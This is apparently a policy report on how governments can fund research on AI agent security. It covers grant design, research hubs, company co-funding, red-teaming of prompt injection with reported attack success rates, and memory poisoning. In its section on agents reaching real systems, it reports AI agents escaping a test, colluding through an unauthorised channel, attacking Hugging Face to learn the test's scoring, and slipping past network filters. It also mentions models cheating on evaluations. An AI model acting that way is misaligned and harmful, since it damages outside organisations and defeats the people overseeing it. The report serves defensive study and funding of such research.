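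PESOSE supports both public software and the communities that maintain it. That is valuable for a protocol, which becomes useless if nobody updates it.

The NSF also funds training. *UB trains future AI, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing workforce* (Hairston, 2026) describes a $500,000 grant on secure agents in manufacturing that will teach 54 students at about $9,300 each. The grant is the cheapest item in this group and adds to the supply of researchers, but the students will finish too late to help with current products.

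AI Forge, which DARPA and the NSF announced in June 2026, pairs universities with the largest AI developers. According to *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), university teams carry out six-month "ventures" while companies supply computing, credits for using their models and liaison staff. The only figure for award size, $750,000 to $3m, is unconfirmed and comes from *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a blog post on a grant-finding company's site.

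Three of the 15 challenges in the first cycle have agents in their titles: making agents' decisions auditable, confining agents securely and defending groups of agents. Others, such as building systems that withstand corrupted training data, concern AI models more generally. By November 2026 the GovSignals site for the programme listed nine broader challenges in place of the original 15. One of these is to keep AI secure and available through compromise and disruption, and to restore it afterwards. A project on cleaning a poisoned memory store could fit there if it served a defence or intelligence purpose. In late November the site still listed 23 October as the date when the next schedule would appear.

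Congress could add to these programmes. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the Reliable AI Research Act as a first step towards faster research on assurance, meaning the discovery and management of failures in AI systems. The group gives no budget for the bill and asks lawmakers both to create programmes and to appropriate money for them. Congress makes these decisions separately, and a new programme has no money without an appropriation, so an official should leave the bill out of any estimate of available funding.

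### Research hubs in practice

Several bodies resemble hubs for agent security but work differently. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, for example, coordinates the work of the NSF, CAISI and another NIST laboratory, but does not give a fixed group of researchers a budget and a building. Besides research, it promotes industry-led standards and open-source protocols, according to ExecutiveGov.

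The NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with about 280 member organisations, is looser still. In May 2026 NIST changed the consortium's name and scope and set up six task groups, none specifically on agents. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not shared records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders cannot tell what the consortium has produced in two years.

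The two centres that NIST runs with MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, have money and facilities, but neither centre's main purpose is to protect agents. NIST committed $20m to them in December 2025, and MITRE contributes its AI laboratory and ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One centre develops agents for factories, and the other develops agents that find and fix cyber threats to power grids, water plants and similar infrastructure. NIST describes both as "two-year sprints". The cyber centre will have to secure its own agents and could publish what it learns.

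Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research has a more suitable remit, which is to study the security of AI as part of national security. The government launched it in November 2024 with £8.22m, and the laboratory invited companies to add to the public money. Its partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. At £160,000 a year for each researcher, £8.22m would pay for ten researchers for about five years.

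Other governments have set up comparable centres for AI safety in general. Canada gave its institute, also called CAISI, C$50m over five years. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University began in 2022 with S$50m and became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. The European Union has funded ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on safe and secure AI. A small country might get more from paying one of these centres to add a team on agents than from founding its own centre. Canada and Australia already put public money into the Alignment Project.

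### Grants that arrive too late

The Challenge Fund was meant to award grants quickly, but its timetable grew longer. At its launch in March 2025, the government promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The UK AI Security Institute originally allowed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two for the full application and four for the decision. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* notice instead gives 12 weeks for shortlisting and another 12 for the decision, with time in between to write the application. A UK AI Security Institute (2025) procurement notice closed on 1 August 2025 and listed 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date. That date may only be a placeholder, but a wait of about eight months is consistent with the slower timetable.

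Marge's slides list Claude Opus 4.5 among the new models of November 2025 and Claude 4.6 among those of February 2026. If a team had applied in November to study Opus 4.5, the model's successor would have come out before the team heard whether it was shortlisted. Research on an agent's memory store goes out of date more slowly than research on a particular model, but vendors update memory stores too.

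The terms of payment also changed. The original page offered monthly payment for work already done, while the later notice offers payment at the end of the project, after UK AISI has approved a final report. A large university can cover a researcher's salary for a year while it waits, but a small nonprofit may be unable to, so a rule meant to protect public money can keep small nonprofits from applying.

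Some funding arrangements are quicker. The UK AI Security Institute planned to decide on Alignment Project applications within ten weeks of the deadline, according to its notice to applicants, *The Alignment Project*, but the government did not announce the first awards until February 2026. ARIA accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter, so a team that misses one review date waits three months for the next instead of a year. Before Scaling Trust began, ARIA also paid for exploratory projects that ran only from December 2025 to February 2026.

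The six-month ventures in AI Forge keep research close to current models, and DARPA (2026) plans to revise the list of challenges just as often. Six months is enough time to build and attack a prototype, but not for a doctoral student's project or a year-long study of how a false entry spreads through a company's records. A longer grant could also keep research current if the team could change the model or product it studies without asking permission each time.

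### Hubs that lose people and direction

Events in 2026 disrupted CAISI, which has lost three leaders, including one before that year's troubles. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page for the renamed body, lists an assessment of a Chinese model released that month.

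Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left earlier, in February 2025. Since Fall resigned, the head of NIST has also been acting director. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) added that officials had been informally asked to report to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think the centre may gain influence and money by working closer to the president. Either way, a company deciding whether to hand over details of a weakness finds it harder to know who will see them.

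CAISI has received $10m in each of the last three fiscal years, which gives it little protection against such shocks. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20m a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100m, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed the higher figure in committee and then withdrew it. Transformer estimates that UK AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press estimates that it is about eight times.

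More money would help with recruitment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that people with the skills to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, and he suggested that they come to government for "tours of duty". Short stays make hiring easier but weaken a hub's main advantage, which is that its staff remember what they tried before. If a fifth of a team of 25 leaves each year, about eight of the original members remain after five years, compared with about 15 if a tenth leaves each year.

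Even a funder that keeps its budget can lose the capacity to run programmes. Congress rejected a proposed 57% cut to the NSF for fiscal 2026 and gave it $8.8bn, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. But the NSF had lost more than 500 workers in 2025. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the administration requested only $4.0bn for the agency in fiscal 2027. The $293m is Department of Energy funding for applying AI to scientific problems and is 29 times CAISI's annual budget.

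A government that wants a hub to outlast a change of minister can place it in a university or nonprofit and commit five years of funding by contract. The host can then pay salaries outside the civil service scale, but the hub will have less access to classified information and to the officials who negotiate with AI developers. An outside host also doesn't guarantee continuity, since NIST designed the MITRE centres' work to last only two years.

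### Companies as co-funders

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6m, about a fifth of the total and enough for 12 projects of average size. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support it. Company funding pays for research that the public budget would not cover, and it may come with access to models. But companies may avoid paying for research that makes their products look bad.

According to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence the choice of projects, and UK AISI oversees the selection. The dates support this for the first round, since the institute had published its research questions and closed applications by September 2025, five months before the government announced OpenAI's pledge. But Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were in the coalition from the start, so the dates cannot rule out that they influenced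 the questions, although their early presence does not prove anything improper.

The project's advisers deserve the same scrutiny as its donors. The government lists Zico Kolter as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, works for Google DeepMind. People with this much expertise nearly always have ties to the industry, and excluding them all would weaken the advisory board. The funder can instead publish those ties next to the advisers' names and keep each adviser out of decisions that affect an employer or its competitors.

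Companies play a larger role in AI Forge. Eight leading developers joined government officials at a workshop in January 2026 to agree on the research challenges, and DARPA later asked universities for short responses to help develop the programme. Marge's slides show the companies as a scientific advisory board and list project selection among the links between the forum and its advisers, which suggests that the companies have some say in which projects are chosen. A governing council led by DARPA and the NSF approves each venture. The companies also appear to receive intellectual property, early software and a pool of potential recruits.

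This arrangement gives researchers problems that matter in practice, but it is less likely to produce a public comparison of the companies' own memory features. The companies did not keep testing off the agenda altogether, since the first-cycle list included credible benchmarks for resistance to attack. It is less clear whether the programme would ever publish results naming the products that failed.

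Industry also runs a fund without a government in charge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5m for 11 grantees, including Apollo Research, which received a grant to work on monitors that detect scheming by agents. An official should check such awards before assuming that no private money is available for a proposal.

The most useful protection is to settle the agenda before accepting any company's money. The public funder would publish the research questions and selection rules, and companies could then pay into a common pool without attaching conditions to particular projects. It would also help to cap each company's share, perhaps at a fifth, so that losing one donor would hurt the programme but not end it.

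### Access to models, products and computing

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary customer account emails the purchasing assistant a false bank account number for a supplier, waits five weeks and asks the assistant to pay that supplier. The payment goes to the right account. The researcher can't tell whether the software didn't store the false number, stored it but didn't retrieve it, or retrieved it but the model didn't act on it. Each explanation implies a different strength in the product, and only the vendor's logs would show which is correct. The researcher also needs written permission, because the attack might breach the vendor's terms of use.

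Most programmes offer simpler help. The Alignment Project can supply cloud computing and credits for commercial models, and AI Forge plans something similar. Credits reduce the cost of running thousands of tests, but they do not give researchers access to the logs or permission to attack a product. A company can also stop supplying credits. ARIA has gone a little further for its competition by being willing to consider shared liability or a safe harbour to protect the Arena's operator from the legal consequences of hostile acts by participants. A grant holder who attacks commercial products would need comparable protection.

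Public funding alone does not give researchers the most advanced computing. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the NSF "will be priced out of" the highest end. She wants many researchers to have access to the level just below it, close enough that their ideas can later move to the most advanced systems. That may be enough to study memory poisoning, because much of the weakness is in the software around the model, which a team can examine with an open-source memory store and a cheaper model. Research on how the newest models distinguish data from instructions depends more on those models' developers.

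Government hubs have had the best access so far. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, and Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in models released in 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate models before release. The Commerce Department removed its web page on those agreements the same month without explanation. CAISI's agreements are voluntary and cover models, but the purchasing assistant's memory belongs to a separate firm that may have no agreement with any government.

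A funder should ask for evidence that researchers will have access to the product they plan to study before it makes a large award. This could be a letter in which the vendor commits to provide access for the length of the project and specifies the version researchers may test, the logs they will receive and the attacks they may attempt. If no vendor will sign, the project has to use open-source products, and the funder should judge the proposal on that basis.

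### Three ways to spend £20m

Suppose a government has £20m for research on memory poisoning. It could award 100 grants of £200,000, award 20 grants of £1m, or set up a hub that employs 25 people for five years at £160,000 a year each. If researchers on grants also cost £160,000 a year, all three options pay for 125 years of work but divide it differently.

| | 100 small grants | 20 large grants | Hub |
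|---|---|---|---|
| Working time for each team | 1.25 person-years | 6.25 person-years | 125 person-years |
| Likely to deliver | Many new attacks and early prototypes | A few defences that work with several vendors' products | Repeated tests, long studies and help after incidents |
| Unlikely to deliver | Maintained software or comparable results | Support after the grant ends | A wide range of competing ideas |
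| Main danger | Duplication and lack of access | A team finishes and disperses | Loss of staff or a change of mandate |

A small grant pays one researcher for 15 months. That is long enough to study one of the four channels through which false entries reach an agent's long-term memory, using one open-source memory store, and to publish the software. If the programme funded 100 such projects, most could fail and it would still produce useful results. But each researcher would choose their own store and definition of a successful attack, so the findings would be hard to combine. One researcher is also unlikely to persuade several vendors to share their logs.

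Writing applications would take researchers a lot of time. If one in ten succeeds, awarding 100 grants requires 1,000 applications. At two weeks each, these would take 2,000 weeks, or about 43 years of work at 46 weeks a year, which is a third of the research time the programme would fund. A two-stage process like UK AISI's would halve that time if the first stage took three days and only 200 applicants went on to write a full proposal.

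A grant of £1m could pay three people for two years and leave £40,000 for other costs. The team might build software that keeps a label on each entry showing where it came from as it passes from firm D's email connector to firm C's store, and test whether an attacker can remove the label. It could reach agreements with a few vendors, but £40,000 would not buy much use of commercial models, so the team would depend heavily on donated credits. After the grant ended, firm C might change its storage format, and the software would stop working.

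The hub could test every major release of firm C's store in the same way for five years, to see whether a defence that worked in the first year still worked in the fourth. It could also keep copies of poisoned stores from real incidents and help companies trace the false entries. This work needs trust and institutional memory, which individual projects rarely build. But the hub could not compel firm C to cooperate, and if its director backed the wrong method, all 25 people might spend years on it.

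Its budget also includes no money for computing, because salaries and related costs take the full £20m. A hub that filled its posts evenly over the first year would spend about £2m less on staff and could use that money for some computing, but it would lose 12.5 person-years of work.

For memory poisoning, a combination looks better than any of the three alone. The government could spend £4m on 20 small grants, £5m on five large ones and £8m on a hub of ten people for five years, with the last £3m for computing and access to models. The small grants would start first, while the hub was still hiring, and the large grants would go to the most promising results. The hub would negotiate with vendors once on behalf of all 25 teams and maintain the software after the teams had finished. Losing two or three of its ten staff would hurt the hub, so it would be safer to place it inside a centre that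 already has access to models.

The government should hold back part of the hub's money until vendors agree to cooperate. Paying ten people for two years would cost £3.2m. If no vendor has provided logs or permission to test its product by the end of that period, the remaining £4.8m would do more good as grants for work on open-source memory stores.

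## Paying for adversarial testing

Once a vendor has agreed to let researchers examine its product, a funder can pay them to attack it, which is called adversarial testing or red-teaming. The result is usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two measures can differ widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Anthropic could accurately cite the first figure and a critic the second, so the grant agreement should settle the terms of the test before anyone runs it.

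### What the agreement should specify

For the purchasing assistant, the terms might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can email the assistant from one supplier's address; knows which tools it has, but cannot see its instructions |
| Attacker's goal | An order at 20% or more above the best quotation, or the price list sent to an outside address |
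| Tasks | 100 ordinary purchasing requests, 30 of them kept from the vendor |
| Defences | Firm A's product as sold, then the same product with its filters and approval rules off |
| Attempts | 25 for each task, with a new text allowed after each failure |
| Success | The log of the ordering system or mail server records the forbidden action |

How much access attackers have in a test affects how far its results apply to real attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analysed attacks by contestants who could read the whole conversation their text would be inserted into and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A test that gives attackers less access will produce a more realistic figure, but may miss an attack that a former employee of the vendor could carry out.

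How often an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's goal. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of AI models that process industrial documents, 65.1% of 3,000 injection attempts succeeded. The average success rate for procurement was 62.8%, but attempts to falsify information in procurement documents succeeded 74% of the time. Testers who only tried to steal the price list would have missed the kind of attack most likely to work.

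Safeguards around a model can reduce the success rate of attacks severalfold. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. A grant holder should report the rates with and without safeguards, because a deployer may buy the model without them.

Even what counts as a successful attack is open to dispute. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) judged the same 14,560 runs by two methods. The two nearly agreed on complete successes, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but not on partial ones, so the share of runs that the attack influenced was 7.6% by one method and 12.6% by the other. Dziemian and colleagues used a stricter definition of success than most. In most of their scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and give the user a final reply that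 hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the published success rate for attacks on it is 8.5%. A manufacturer that wants to know how often it would lose money needs the 16% figure.

### The hijacking evaluation of January 2025

CAISI's January 2025 evaluation shows how much a result can depend on who writes the attacks. CAISI staff used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a hostile one hidden in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

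The strongest of those existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so that an attack could not score well just by fitting the examples its writers had seen. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same agent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need detailed knowledge of a target's working environment.

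CAISI also compared five hostile tasks of very different severity. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Downloading and running a malicious program often succeeded and could enable many further attacks. Stealing the user's files rarely succeeded, but CAISI warns that a low rate is no reason to neglect such a serious harm.

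A funder can combine an attack's success rate and the damage it does by asking for the expected loss. Suppose an attack that leaks the manufacturer's price list works 40% of the time and costs £2,000, while one that redirects a £50,000 payment works 4% of the time. The expected loss per attempt is £800 for the leak and £2,000 for the payment. The payment attack therefore deserves attention first, which the average success rate of 22% would not show.

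The model in this evaluation is now two years old, so the percentages don't measure current products. CAISI's method is still useful, particularly its use of held-back tasks and separate rates for each harm.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

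1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 25, this is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Even a 5% success rate per email would therefore let in most attackers who try 25 times.

CAISI's own figures show that the formula can mislead. When its staff tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so in about a fifth of cases the attack must have failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Repeating an attack can help because a model's answers vary from run to run, but it will not help if the model reliably detects the trick.

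The average for a single attempt cannot show how much repetition will help. These three imaginary products all have a 5% success rate over 100 tasks:

| How the weakness is spread | After 1 attempt | After 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Each task fails 5% of the time | 5% | 72% |
| 50 tasks fail 10% of the time, and 50 never fail | 5% | 46% |
| 5 tasks always fail, and 95 never fail | 5% | 5% |

The vendor of the last product would only need to fix its failures on five tasks, while the first product has a general weakness. A funder can distinguish these cases only if the grant holder runs every task more than once and reports the results for each task.

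Results for Claude Opus 4.5 lie between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The formula is reasonably close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, probably because attacks succeed early on the weak cases and leave the resistant ones.

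The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. CAISI repeated the same attacks, but a real attacker who learns from a failure may have a better chance the next time.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers that learn. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting round a model's rules. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used several attack methods. One has a language model reword an attack, tries the new versions on the defended system, and keeps the best for further rewording. Against most of the defences, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

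| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |

Filters that inspect text before the model acts on it did little better. Three of the four failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information. Since a determined attacker may find out how a product works, a funded test should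 include a round in which the attackers have read the product's documentation.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded on all of them. The comparison favours the participants because there were hundreds of them, but it suggests that a testing budget should pay for people as well as computing.

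The defences can still be useful despite these results. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence alone, and they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. For the manufacturer, a filter that forces a thief to spend a week instead of an hour may be worth having. A grant holder should therefore report how many attempts and hours each successful attack took, along with the success rate.

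### A competition against 13 models

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed used human attackers on a larger scale. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks at the end of 2025, with sponsorship from UK AISI and leading AI developers. CAISI helped with the method of analysis, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, hijacking every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

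The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Attacks on tool-using agents, the type most like the purchasing assistant, succeeded most often, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that coding agents resisted attacks best because their scenarios came from real transcripts and so resembled the models' safety training. If so, the gap may be due as much to the familiarity of the scenarios as to the security of coding agents.

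The prizes came to $40,000, less than the smallest grant from UK AISI's Challenge Fund and under $5 for each successful attack. The full cost also included building the scenarios, running the platform and supplying the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on an earlier, much larger contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents using 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

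Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a model anyone can download, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A grant holder who cannot get access to a leading product and tests a cheaper model instead may therefore find attacks that reveal little about stronger models, and a defence that stops those attacks may stop only easy ones.

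The results also strengthen the case for shared funding. One attack template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A vendor that discovered it alone would have had no commercial reason to warn the others.

A competition is a poor way to rank products with similar results. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people accounted for much of the success. Most attacks ran only once against a given model, and many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The organisers also had vendors switch off their filters, and most models ran without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. The difference between 0.5% and 8.5% is large enough to be meaningful despite these problems, but this evidence is too weak for a public buyer to choose between models at 1.0%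 and 1.3%.

### Results from 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition at least five times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Scores have improved a great deal. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The choice of model still matters, since attackers beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

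Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but by the same 3 ÷ *n* approximation used for the sample call on permissions, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be about 2.3%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and attackers will look for scenarios unlike those tested.

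Fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Gray Swan competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, which Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026. The team replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that worked in eight pairs, shared notes and built on one another's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 66 scenarios. Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each withstood it in only one.

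Attackers succeeded against Argon in 13 of the 100 scenarios within the first 150 attempts, and in 21 of the remaining 87, or 24%, within the next 170. If their chance of success per attempt had stayed the same, they would have succeeded in about 15% of the remaining scenarios. They were apparently improving faster than the easy scenarios were running out.

The strength of the attacker also changed the result. Argon withstood every attack for 150 attempts when the attacking agents were based on three smaller Gemini models. Only agents based on Argon broke through in large numbers. Testers should therefore report which model they used for the attack, and retest a product that has passed when a stronger attacking model comes out.

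The 34% may be a poor forecast of thefts. Kurakin and colleagues asked the attackers to trigger an unrelated but harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. A model that would refuse to send money to a stranger might still do that. Google's defences outside the model were also turned off. With 100 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 44%. Since the team works for Google DeepMind, someone outside the company should check the wide gap between Argon and the downloadable models.

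Kurakin and colleagues also report that most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse, so nobody else can run them when a new model appears. The only reproducible open-source attacker the team found succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against a smaller Gemini model with its defences on. A version of the team's own attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80, with at most 25 attempts at each. A grant holder who relied on the open-source tool would make the product being tested look safer than it is. A publicly funded research hub could keep a strong attacker up to date and run it for grant holders. Whether to publish the attacks could then be decided separately.

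### How testing goes wrong

The simplest way to get false confidence in a product is to test it with old attacks. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and similar test sets had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Fixed attacks are still a cheap, useful first check, because a product that fails them needs no further testing. Funding should then go to automated attackers that adapt, and after that to human testers, who can concentrate on whatever the software failed to break.

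Developers can also train their models on the test. Nasr and colleagues criticise defences that are trained on known attacks and then tested on similar ones. The Gray Swan competition makes this easier because the organisers give each developer the attacks on its own models so that it can improve those models. That is a good use of the attacks, but a model's later score on them will partly reflect whether its developer studied them. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic kept the web environments in its browser tests out of training. A public funder can go further by having someone other than the vendor write and hold part of the test. Each run on a vendor's servers may reveal the secret tasks to the vendor, so the agreement should forbid the vendor from keeping them or training on them.

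Testing a model without its surrounding software may make the product look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Such a test leaves out filters and approval rules that would stop some attacks, as well as the memory, tools and permissions that make others possible. The results VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6 vary too much between test conditions for a single number to describe the model. It withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no safeguards. When it operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

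Hayum and colleagues list ten features of a deployment that determine its risk, including whether hostile text can change the agent's plan, whether its actions can be undone and whether a person has to approve the serious ones. A grant holder can record these features next to each result so deployers can see how closely the tested product resembles their own. The Beam report describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software customers use, which is closer to what the manufacturer needs. Testing whether a planted memory does harm weeks later, or how well a product recovers, requires a longer study.

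The scoring can fail too. Nasr and colleagues warn that AI models used as judges can be fooled, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Agents under test can also exploit the scoring, and CAISI has published an account of how models cheat on evaluations. For example, checking whether the ordering system received an order is safer than relying on the agent or another model to report that it was placed.

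### When agents under test reach real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, in the most serious failure of containment that year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI says that the attack had ended on 13 July, and that it established on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

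Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had also found break-ins by its models at three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. UK AISI saw similar behaviour in its own runs, but the targets were simulated, so the tests revealed the behaviour without harming a real organisation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

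These tests measured how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, whereas a hijacking test measures how well they resist instructions from outsiders. But a hijacking test also gives an agent tools and then tries to make it do harm. When CAISI tested whether an agent would run a malicious program, it gave the agent a command line inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, instead of on a real user's machine. Most hijacking tests need much less protection, because the tools only pretend to send an email or place an order. The conditions in a grant should therefore depend on what the agent could do if the test environment failed. For an agent that can run programs or reach a network, they might include the following:

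- The test environment has no connection to the internet, and the agent sees copies of any websites it needs. A filter on the connection is weaker protection. In September, Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had slipped past one and consulted an outside chatbot.
- The passwords, access keys and bank details in the test are worthless anywhere else.
- Agents in separate runs cannot communicate, and the scoring software runs where none of them can reach it.
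- Someone who did not build the environment tries to break out of it before the first run and after every change.
- A person monitors the runs as they happen and can stop all of them at once.

The grant holder also needs written permission from every company whose systems the attack will touch. For the purchasing assistant, that means the manufacturer and firms A to D, and the cloud provider if its terms forbid such tests. Nasr and colleagues told all the companies whose models they used about the purpose and scope of their contest. The permission should list the dates, accounts and types of attack it covers, and the systems that are off limits. If a supplier has not signed, the permission cannot cover its sales agent, and the researchers should build an imitation of that agent or leave it out.

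Liability is harder to settle. A vendor can promise not to sue over attacks it has permitted, a kind of safe harbour that ARIA was willing to consider for its competition. But that promise does not bind an outsider whose computers the agent damages. Universities and small firms may not apply if they have to bear all of that risk, but a grant holder has less reason to be careful if the government bears it all. A reasonable division would make the grant holder liable, up to its insurance limit, for damage that results from breaking the containment conditions, and have the government cover damage that occurs even though the grant holder met them. The official should confirm before the award that an insurer will sell such a policy.

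The agreement should also require the grant holder to stop testing after an escape, preserve the records, and notify the funder and the owner of the affected system within a fixed time, such as 24 hours. A large company can afford to stop. After its own incidents, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. But a small laboratory paid only for completed tests would lose income by reporting an escape, so the grant should keep paying salaries during an investigation. The funder should release the money for attacks only after an independent engineer has approved the test environment.

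## Paying for research on memory protection and recovery

A hijacking test usually ends when the attacker succeeds or runs out of attempts. The email with the false bank account number did no harm for five weeks, so a test that ended the day it arrived would have counted it as a failed attack.

Resilience is how well a system detects a successful attack, limits the damage and recovers. It can be poor even if the attack success rate is low. In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues gave agents a series of ordinary tasks in settings such as an office or a bank, and hid a hostile text, tuned to each memory system, in the first task. With Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first task in 9.68% of runs, and during at least one later task in 39.78%. With Graphiti, the figures were 4.30% and 30.11%. A funder that paid only for testing on the first task would have thought Graphiti was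 nearly safe.

### What resilience research measures

| Measure | What the project records | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
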